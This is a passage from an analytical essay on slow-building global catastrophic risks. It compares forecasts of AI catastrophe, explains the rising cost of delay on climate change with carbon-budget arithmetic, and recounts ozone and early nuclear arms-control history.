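The other recent figures are hard to compare because their thresholds differ so much. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The panel's threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the 2022 tournament's, which makes its figures look far more alarming. It counted more than a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, while the tournament's threshold was the death of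 a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people. At the severe end, the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes at about 5% in March 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that AI accounted for about three percentage points of that.

### Whether a 1% chance is enough

Suppose the right figure for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity this century is 1%, less than half of the superforecasters' estimate. The 2022 tournament offers something to compare it with. These are the superforecasters' median probabilities by 2100, as Hadshar reports them:

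| Danger | Kills over 10% of people within five years | Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

At 1%, AI would be as likely as natural pandemics to cause such a catastrophe, and 20 times as likely as everything in the last row combined. Asteroids are only part of that row, yet RAND assessed them in the study that Congress required. The Lancet Commission excluded asteroids as too unlikely but kept naturally occurring pandemics. A 1% risk from AI is high enough to include by either standard, and it implies an expected toll of at least eight million deaths.

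AI would lose its place only if the true probability were far lower. Some people think it is. Hadshar lists an estimate by a writer named Fodor of 0.0005% for extinction by 2120, which is below the tournament's figure for extinction from natural causes. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its researchers guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less prone to this, but this wasn't tested in the tournament.

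Most forecasters' estimates fall in a range where the exact figure matters more for deciding how much priority to give AI than for deciding whether it counts as a global catastrophic risk. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of them, the superforecasters ended up giving more to nuclear weapons than to AI.

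### When severity stands in for probability

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can make almost any risk look urgent. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. Hardly anybody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition, so whoever supplies the estimate can make the danger look as large or small as they like.

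The Homeland Security News Wire article *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* criticizes the AI debate, arguing that analysts should examine capability, likelihood and consequence separately. It gives an example from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere.

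No outcome could have been more severe than an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, but physicists also checked whether it could happen. The reaction could sustain itself only if it released energy faster than the surrounding air lost it. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated both rates and found that the air would lose energy faster. The first atomic test went ahead in 1945.

This worked because the question came down to comparing two quantities that physicists knew how to calculate. There was still a small risk that they had made a mistake, since a calculation is never much more reliable than the people who check it. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about six megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

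### The trouble with p(doom)

People in the AI industry call their personal estimate of an AI apocalypse their "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit as making up a number to avoid thinking through a complicated question. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the 10% sounds scientific, as though Hubinger had private knowledge, but has no data behind it.

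The figures are also not clearly defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but "doom" can mean extinction to one person and permanent loss of power to another. Even the date can change when an estimate is repeated. Shendruk's essay turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which more than halves the period and makes the same 10% a much more extreme forecast.

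A forecast also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. An estimate of 2% might mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but governments will probably act in time. The worried participants who lowered their figures after GPT-4 made the second kind of judgement. Citing such a figure as a reason for governments to do nothing would be a mistake, because it already assumes that they will probably act.

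Breakthrough Journal's essay argues that forecasters should spell out the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind their arithmetic. That is a fair request when a forecast is only a number, such as "10%", though Carlsmith's chain of probabilities already does much of this. The essay also calls for more attention to disasters that fall short of extinction, which the tournament partly addresses with its separate question about the death of 10% of the population.

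### Why ignorance is not a low probability

Supporters of these estimates reply that nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way Bethe and Konopinski calculated the risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The outcome depends on what training produces, who uses it and how well defenders respond, and no known law relates these factors. Vox observed in 2023 that policymakers had no scientific consensus on AI to guide them, and the 2026 estimates suggest that they still don't. Climate change, by contrast, has a body of agreed findings.

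The lack of a calculation does not make the probability of an AI catastrophe small. Someone who puts it at 0.01% is claiming that about one in 10,000 judgements made with the same confidence would turn out wrong, and a person who knows very little about how AI will develop can't justify that claim. Knowing little is not a reason to say 50% either, because there are many possible disasters and they can't all have a 50% chance of happening.

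Uncertainty about which experts to trust also raises the estimate. Suppose a reader sees one chance in 240 that the AI experts of 2022 were right to put the chance of a catastrophe at 12%, and otherwise puts it at zero. The reader's estimate is then 12% divided by 240, or 0.05%, which is the tournament's figure for asteroids, volcanoes and the rest. Anyone who trusts the experts more than that has to rate a catastrophe from AI as more likely than one from those dangers.

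This reasoning would lend weight to any frightening number, even an invented one, so the 12% needs evidence. The break-ins of July 2026 provide some, mainly for the early and middle steps of the invented chain and much less for the last two. Even if the incidents persuaded someone to put each of the first four steps at 90%, the overall probability would be 16% with the last two steps at 50% each, and less than 0.2% with those two at 5% each.

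## Climate change: what delay costs when a problem builds slowly

Scientists can calculate much about global warming from physical laws, including roughly how much harder it becomes to limit with each year of waiting, but nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe that way. Governments have had serious warnings about warming since 1979 and have acted late. This record makes climate change the best-documented slow-onset catastrophe, meaning one whose causes build up over years or decades, even if the final harm arrives suddenly.

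The definition depends on how the causes develop, so a dam that corrodes for 30 years and bursts in a minute is a slow-onset disaster. UN climate negotiators use the term "slow onset events" more narrowly, for harms that themselves arrive gradually. Governments listed these at the 2010 talks in Cancún, and they include rising seas, retreating glaciers and spreading deserts. Hurricanes are not on the list because they strike within hours. But decades of emissions can make hurricanes stronger, so a hurricane can still be part of a slow-onset catastrophe.

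### Why levelling off does not stop warming

Much of the carbon dioxide (CO2) from a power station stays in the air for centuries, so the gas accumulates like water in a bath with a nearly blocked drain. A small cut in emissions doesn't lower the amount of CO2 in the air.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, finds that warming rises almost linearly with total CO2 emissions. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C (likely range 0.27°C to 0.63°C). People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which comes to roughly 1.1°C of warming at the central estimate.

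The same ratio shows that warming continues even if emissions stop growing. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) gives a projected total of 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2026, including the effects of deforestation. If emissions stayed at that level, CO2 alone would add about 0.02°C a year, or 0.2°C a decade. Emissions growth has slowed to an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026). This slowdown only keeps the rate of warming from rising much further. Holding the temperature steady at any level requires reaching net zero, when people remove as much CO2 from the air as they add.

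Some of the harm also comes long after its cause. Ice sheets and the deep ocean take centuries to adjust to warmer air, so seas will keep rising long after the temperature stops rising. Early signs can be misleading too. Between 1998 and 2012, natural variation partly hid the warming at the surface, although the oceans kept heating up. Anyone judging the problem by surface temperatures alone could have concluded in 2012 that it was easing.

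In *Earth system commitments due to delayed mitigation* (2016), the climate physicists Pfister and Stocker compared the warming people see with the warming they have made unavoidable. They ran a climate model through more than 1,000 scenarios in which emissions rise for a while and then fall steadily. While emissions grow by 2% a year, the eventual peak temperature climbs 3 to 7.5 times as fast as the warming already observed, depending mainly on how quickly the world can cut emissions once it starts.

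### What each year of delay adds

A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. If the budget is *B* and current yearly emissions are *E*, the budget would last *B*/*E* years at today's rate.

Suppose emissions start falling now by a constant fraction *s* each year. After *t* years they are *E*e^(−*st*), and adding them up for all future years gives a total of *E*/*s*. For the total to equal the budget, *s* must be *E*/*B*. If governments instead wait *d* years with emissions flat, they use up *dE* of the budget first, and the required cut becomes

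*s* = *E* / (*B* − *dE*) = 1 / (*B*/*E* − *d*).

With a budget that would last 40 years, the formula gives these results:

| Years of delay | Years of budget left | Required cut per year | Added by one more year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.06 points |
| 10 | 30 | 3.3% | 0.1 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5% | 0.3 points |
| 30 | 10 | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 35 | 5 | 20% | 5 points |

The last column shows why delay is tempting. Early on, a finance minister who postpones the cuts by a year raises the required cut by an amount too small to notice, and so does the next minister. After 30 years, one more year of delay raises it by about 17 times as much as the first year did. If emissions grow during the delay, as they did for most of the past half-century, the required cut rises faster than the table shows.

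The actual budgets are now much smaller than 40 years of emissions. Portfolio reports that, from the start of 2027, the world can emit 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. At 43.3 billion tonnes a year, the 2°C budget would last about 24 years, so under the formula emissions must fall by about 4.2% a year, starting at once. The required cuts are 8.5% a year for 1.7°C and 29% for 1.5°C.

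According to Pfister and Stocker, economic models suggest that emissions cuts above 5% a year are probably not feasible. If emissions stay flat, limiting warming to 2°C will require cuts faster than that from around the end of 2030. Had cuts begun in 1990, the remaining carbon budget would have been larger by the roughly 1,300 billion tonnes the world has emitted since then, and cuts of a little over 1% a year would have been enough.

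These figures are less exact than they look. A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project, the research group that calculates the budgets, had put the 2°C budget at 1,055 billion tonnes. That is only 20 billion more, although the world emitted about 43 billion tonnes in the meantime, so the researchers must have revised their estimate upwards by some 23 billion. A revision of that size adds about half a year of emissions at the current rate, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve.

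### From the Charney report to the Emissions Gap Report

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney to examine the early climate models. The group estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. It also warned that the oceans could delay the visible warming for decades. In the foreword to the group's report, the scientist Verner Suomi wrote that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C, with a narrower range.

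In 1992, thirteen years after Charney's report, governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate but sets no binding limit on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits, though only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country accepted the goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C, and each writes its own pledge. Meanwhile, CO2 emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 20 billion tonnes in 1979 to 23 billion in 1992 and 35 billion in 2015, and are projected to be 38.2 billion in 2026.

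The response lag is the time between the first credible warning of a danger and measures that reduce it. For climate change, the lag is 13 years if measured to a treaty without emissions limits, 36 years if measured to a temperature goal that nearly all countries share, and 47 years so far if measured to a lasting fall in global emissions. Fossil emissions will probably drop by 0.4% in 2026, but researchers attribute part of the fall to the oil shock from the war in Iran. According to Gulf News, the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré told reporters that emissions are likely to rebound once the oil tensions ease.

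Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the emissions cuts countries have promised with the cuts needed to limit warming. Its figures follow the same curve as the formula, though the percentages differ somewhat because UNEP counts all greenhouse gases and uses fixed periods. Galey and Hood (2019) reported in *Slash emissions now or face climate disaster, UN warns* that if serious action had begun in 2010, emissions would have had to fall by 0.7% a year to limit warming to 2°C and by 3.3% a year for 1.5°C. UNEP (2019) put the cuts needed over the decade after its report at 2.7% and 7.6% a year.

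UNEP's report for 2026 has given up on meeting the 1.5°C goal without a substantial overshoot. The best pathway it assesses lets warming peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and gives an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) sets out what that would take:

- Measured against 2025, emissions have to be 18% lower by 2030, 45% lower by 2035 and 69% lower by 2040. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* puts this at 6% a year until 2035.
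- Countries' latest pledges, if they keep them all, would deliver 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035.
- People would also have to take about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 out of the air this century and store it for good. That is about eight years of emissions, and UNEP is not sure that anyone can do it.

Warming reaches 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C with the pledges. Five more years at today's emissions, roughly 200 billion tonnes, would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, which agrees with the IPCC's ratio of warming to emissions.

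### What waiting costs in money

Cutting emissions quickly costs more in total than cutting them slowly, because the cheap cuts run out. For example, if the yearly cost rises with the square of the rate of cutting, cutting twice as fast costs four times as much each year for half as many years, so the total doubles.

*Economics of limiting cumulative CO2 emissions* (2017) uses a simplified model of the world economy to compare two ways of limiting cumulative emissions to 300 billion tonnes of carbon. That is about 1,100 billion tonnes of CO2, close to today's budget for 2°C. One pathway makes early cuts, while the other postpones more of them. Postponing saves at most 0.1% of world output in the early years and later costs several percent. With world output at about $120 trillion, that would mean saving up to $120 billion a year now and paying several trillion a year later.

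The comparison leaves out climate damage because both pathways emit the same total. It also depends heavily on assumptions, which can change the estimated cost of meeting a target more than tenfold.

One of those assumptions is the discount rate, which economists use to convert future costs into today's money. At 3.5% a year, a cost 20 years away counts for half as much as the same cost now, which would cancel the doubling in the earlier example. A later paper, *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018), finds that delay is less expensive when interest rates are high or the economy grows fast. But as the deadline approaches, the cost of each further year of delay rises at an increasing rate. A high discount rate can therefore justify starting slowly, but it is much harder to use it to justify waiting until the carbon budget is nearly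 gone.

Delay can also make a target impossible to meet at any price. In *Economic mitigation challenges*, Luderer, Pietzcker and colleagues (2013) linked models of the energy system, the economy and the climate to find which temperature limits the world could still achieve. With broad cuts after 2015 and every technology available, they found that staying below 2°C was likely and the economic impact moderate. Waiting another 15 years raised the lowest achievable limit by up to about 0.4°C, chiefly because of the economic strain of the rapid change that would then be needed.

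### Equipment that lasts forty years

A large coal-fired power station emits about six million tonnes of CO2 a year and can run for 40 years. An official who approves one is therefore approving some 240 million tonnes, most of which will be emitted after that official has retired. Building steelworks, ships and gas boilers also leads to years of emissions, though the timescales differ.

If all equipment lasted 40 years and its owners had bought it evenly over time, 2.5% of it would wear out each year. Replacing only the worn-out equipment with clean equipment would cut emissions by 2.5% of the starting level each year, without scrapping anything that still worked. The table gives the same rate for a 40-year budget with no delay. To cut emissions by 5% a year, owners would have to scrap about as much working equipment as wears out. Cuts therefore become much more painful once they exceed the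 rate at which equipment wears out.

That is how a technology becomes locked in, meaning that institutions, investments and interests have made it very hard to give up or change. A government that closes a ten-year-old power station has to compensate its owners or defeat them politically, and the workers and towns that depend on it will usually side with the owners. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) describes a current example, in which the US government has ordered coal-fired power stations to stay open longer than their owners had planned. UNEP's best pathway would require the world to cut coal-fired electricity by at least 75% by 2035.

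The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO2 if it ran for its normal life. That is more than today's entire remaining carbon budget for 1.7°C, though some of the 660 billion tonnes has already been emitted. "Locked into Copenhagen pledges", a study described in Carbon Brief's *Current UN climate targets could push two degree limit out of reach*, found that delaying sufficient cuts until 2030 would make the transition more expensive and leave fewer technologies to choose from. Fossil fuels fit the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its harms, though the harms of fossil fuels were already fairly well known by 1979.

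### Whether waiting made clean energy cheap

Waiting has also had a benefit. Solar panels cost about 90% less in 2020 than in 2010, so a government that started cutting emissions in 2020 could buy far more clean power for the same money. Scripps News reports that since the Paris Agreement, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as expected, and solar power seven times as fast. According to Portfolio, solar and wind power avoided 0.28 billion tonnes of emissions in 2010 and will probably avoid 4.6 billion in 2026. On this view, a crash programme in 1990 would have locked the world into technology that was expensive and performed poorly.

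The fall in price depended on people buying panels, though, not on time passing. For decades, the price of solar panels has dropped by about a fifth each time total production has doubled, and demand drove that production. For much of that period, buyers relied on government support. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for 20 years. Chinese factories then expanded to meet the demand. A 2018 study by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found that public and private research contributed most to the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012, and that policies to enlarge the market played a key role by encouraging private research and larger factories.

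Some of the decline in solar panel prices would probably have happened anyway, because solar manufacturers borrowed a good deal from the computer chip industry, which did not depend on climate policy. Nobody can say exactly how much panels would cost if every government had waited, but it would almost certainly be more than they cost now.

In 2013, Myles Allen and Thomas Stocker distinguished investing now to cut emissions faster later from "pure procrastination". Only the investment lowers the cost of future cuts. They also tested two common reasons for delay, that the climate seemed slightly less sensitive to CO2 than scientists had thought and that cutting soot and methane would be easier than cutting CO2. According to Carbon Brief's *No time for delay in cutting greenhouse gas emissions say IPCC scientists*, they found that neither gives more time to act. They calculated that an effort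 that would have held warming to 2°C if started in 2010 would let it peak at 2.2°C if started in 2015.

The objection does hold against very deep cuts in 1990. They would not have been worth the cost, because they would have meant replacing working equipment with solar panels that hardly anyone could afford. Cuts of 1% a year, with generous support for new technology, would not have required this.

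### A catastrophe without extinction

Most climate scientists do not expect warming to wipe out humanity, and RAND's extinction study took the same view of ordinary warming. The 2022 US Act's definition of existential risk counts only extinction, so it leaves out climate change, except perhaps for extreme and improbable warming.

Climate change meets the broader tests for a global catastrophic risk. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress alone. At that rate, it would take 40 years to reach Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths. Losses would reach their other threshold, $10 trillion, sooner, since 1% of today's world output each year adds up to that in under nine years. Their examples are mostly single events, so one could object to adding up deaths over decades,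 but the Lancet Commission adds up losses in the same way and includes climate change on its list.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk is harder to meet. Climate change would meet it only if warming caused a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, or triggered another catastrophe, such as nuclear war. The IPCC says that abrupt changes, including rapid melting of Antarctic ice and the death of large forests, cannot be ruled out and become more likely as temperatures rise. It has only medium confidence that the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe will not collapse before 2100. UNEP estimates a one-in-four chance that warming will exceed 3°C under current policies.

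Climate change is a global catastrophic risk because it is very likely to cause great harm. If it is also an existential risk, that is because of extreme outcomes that are unlikely. Delay worsens both risks, since each extra tenth of a degree of warming adds to the expected harm and raises the chance of the extreme outcomes.

### Why governments acted sooner on ozone

Governments acted much faster on another slow-building atmospheric problem, the loss of ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal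 Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had established that CFCs were causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss there in 1985, but some researchers suspected winds or the solar cycle, and aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements in the month of the signing. Scientists had not found a clear loss of ozone elsewhere in the world. The negotiators relied mainly on laboratory chemistry and on models of what would happen if CFC production kept growing.

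The evidence on climate was in a similar state in 1992. Scientists understood the mechanism and had models that predicted serious harm, but they had not yet confidently separated the human effect from natural variation. Better knowledge therefore cannot explain much of the difference between the two responses.

The size of the change explains more. CFCs were a business worth a few billion dollars, and a small number of chemical companies made nearly all of them, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. Fossil fuels supplied more than four fifths of the world's commercial energy, and almost every voter bought them. CFC makers could also expect to sell the replacements, whereas oil companies had no such prospect, or at least did not believe they had.

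But CFC makers did not have those replacements ready. DuPont had cut back its research into them around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. As with solar panels, policy did much to produce the technology that made the policy affordable.

The treaty's design helped too. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a factory couldn't escape the rules by moving. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Governments could also tighten the limits as evidence came in. In 1988, after a large scientific review found that ozone was declining over the Northern Hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries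 forward to 1996.

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole probably sped up international action, since a hole in the sky frightens people more than a rising line on a graph. Even so, the first binding international limits on CFCs took effect in 1989, 15 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Like CO2, CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is still recovering. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

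## Nuclear weapons: what the early failure to control them cost

A nuclear war could destroy hundreds of cities in a few hours, but it would still be a slow-onset catastrophe because governments spent decades building the weapons. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, all of them American, and about 70,300 nuclear warheads by 1986. Scientists had predicted an arms race before the first bomb existed, and in 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs under certain conditions.

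### The plans of 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 that only international control could prevent an arms race, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little under five years later.

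In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, with a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power corporation. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied the main ideas. The panel thought inspections alone would not be enough, because if every country ran its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to spot one secret diversion among thousands of lawful shipments. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines and the dangerous plants. Inspectors could then treat any national uranium mine as a violation without having to prove what the ore was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the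 scheme broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept most of it but insisted that punishment for violators be certain and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that failure would make every man "the slave of fear". The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, judged this prophecy all too accurate.

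Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb, then destroy every existing one within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

The two plans differed mainly in who had to take the first risk. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs. If the Americans had then walked away, they would have lost nothing and learned a great deal about Soviet uranium. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and its scientific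 progress, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at the start.

### Whether anyone could have controlled the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. Historians believe Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control, and from August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, so even an honest Soviet government would have had reason to refuse them.

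American support was shallow too. The army was sending its soldiers home, and officials saw the bomb as the cheapest way to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Most looked no more than a decade ahead, and many expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and lacked the skill to use it quickly.

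The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also rested on two mistaken technical assumptions. The first was that chemists could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is impossible. The second was that usable uranium was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling every mine was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). Even if the Soviet Union had agreed to the plan in 1946, governments would have had to redesign it within about ten years.

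The consequences of this failure are more fairly judged against a world that adopted some limit short of abolition while arsenals were small, such as a cap on the number of bombs or an early ban on testing. Abolishing the bomb in 1946 was probably never possible, and nobody can say how likely a weaker limit was.

### From 20 bombs to 70,300 warheads

The number of nuclear weapons passed 100 in 1949 and had passed 10,000 by 1959. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

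The world's nuclear arsenal peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate by the Federation of American Scientists. By January 2026 it had fallen 83%, to 12,187. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts 9,745 of those in military stockpiles. Of the stockpiled warheads, 4,012 are on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert. The warheads outside the stockpiles are retired and await dismantling.

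The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States keep dismantling retired ones. The number that armed forces could use rose by roughly 130 during 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). China, whose arsenal is growing fastest, has about 620 warheads.

### What nobody knew until the 1980s

For most of the arms race, military planners did not know the worst thing their weapons might do. They counted deaths from blast, heat and radioactive fallout, and even fallout had surprised them. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb test that was larger than expected dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat about 130 kilometres away, and one of the crew died. In 1975, the US National Academy of Sciences studied the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war. It expected severe damage to the ozone layer and thought any change in the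 climate would probably be small, though it did not rule out a larger one.

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks, studying the same damage to the ozone layer, noticed that earlier work had left out the smoke from burning cities and forests. A year later five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published the first estimates of how the smoke would affect temperatures. Some of them had studied dust storms that cool the surface of Mars. Fires would carry black soot high into the air, where it would absorb sunlight and cool the ground below, an effect the five scientists called nuclear winter. Soot that rose above the rain clouds could stay up for years, where rain would not wash it out.

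In the study's main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the middle of the northern continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C within weeks. An attack of 100 megatons, about 1% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, could cause almost as much cooling if all of it hit cities.

Those temperatures were too low because the model left out the oceans, which store heat. By 1986, better models predicted less cooling. In later models the cooling lasted longer, and in 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that famine after a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper air. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos found that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot there than others had assumed.

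By 1983 the two superpowers already had around 60,000 warheads. The nuclear winter finding implied that a country could starve its own people by attacking, even if the enemy never fired back. If scientists had known this in the 1950s, it would have been a strong argument against building tens of thousands of warheads. The total kept growing for three more years after 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, later said that the nuclear winter studies had been a great spur to act.

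### How the bomb became locked in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January, examines how a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons came to stay. Political scientists say that leaders "securitise" an issue when they persuade people that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures. "Macrosecuritisation" means doing this on behalf of all humanity. Bohr and others attempted it in the 1940s, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

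By the time most people recognised the threat, a great deal depended on the bomb. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war in Europe. Laboratories, air forces and whole towns relied on the programme, and by one American estimate the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, described by the British academic David Collingridge in 1980, in which control is easiest early on, when people do not yet know or agree what harm a technology will do.

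The dilemma only partly fits the bomb. In 1946 people knew enough about the danger for international control to become official American policy, but control was still not easy. Some of the tools for it also arrived later. Soviet leaders refused to admit Western inspectors for decades, and Summerscales explains that the deadlock eased once satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling let each side watch the other from a distance. Delay made disarmament politically harder but easier to check, much as delay on climate change allowed solar panels to get cheaper while power stations locked in emissions.

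The article's other explanation is how people treat rare disasters. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, had made much the same case. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and few people alive remember Hiroshima. In a 2019 poll, about a quarter of young Russians could not name a time when anyone had used the bomb. A long safe period also makes people careless. NASA's managers grew more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle with each successful flight, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986.

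Many people expect a nuclear war, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In the 1980s, 44% of the students in one study at the University of New Hampshire thought the chance of a nuclear war before 2000 was at least even, but only 12% were doing anything about the arms race. More than half were active on other causes. When pollsters asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, they most often answered that it was a distant worry, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. Rendall adds that Americans and Russians both tend to want disarmament but doubt that it is feasible. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Nuclear Complacency Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar mood today, a passive acceptance of a new arms race.

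Postponing the problem may be in the interest of the people who do it. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves four years then has a 96% chance of leaving office without one. Meanwhile the country enjoys whatever protection and status the weapons provide. If war comes, the survivors' descendants will suffer much of the harm, perhaps for centuries, and they have no vote. Each generation can make the same calculation and pass the weapons on to the next.

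### A danger that lasts as long as the weapons

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does. The risk of an asteroid strike, for example, lasts until people can deflect asteroids. A transition risk ends once people have come safely through a change. The feared ignition of the atmosphere by the first atomic explosion was a transition risk, which ended within seconds of the test in 1945. Nuclear war is a state risk because it remains possible while the weapons exist.

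A small yearly chance adds up over a long period. If the chance of a nuclear war is *p* in each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table uses an invented rate of 1% a year over 80 years, about the time since 1945.

| Yearly chance | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 55% |
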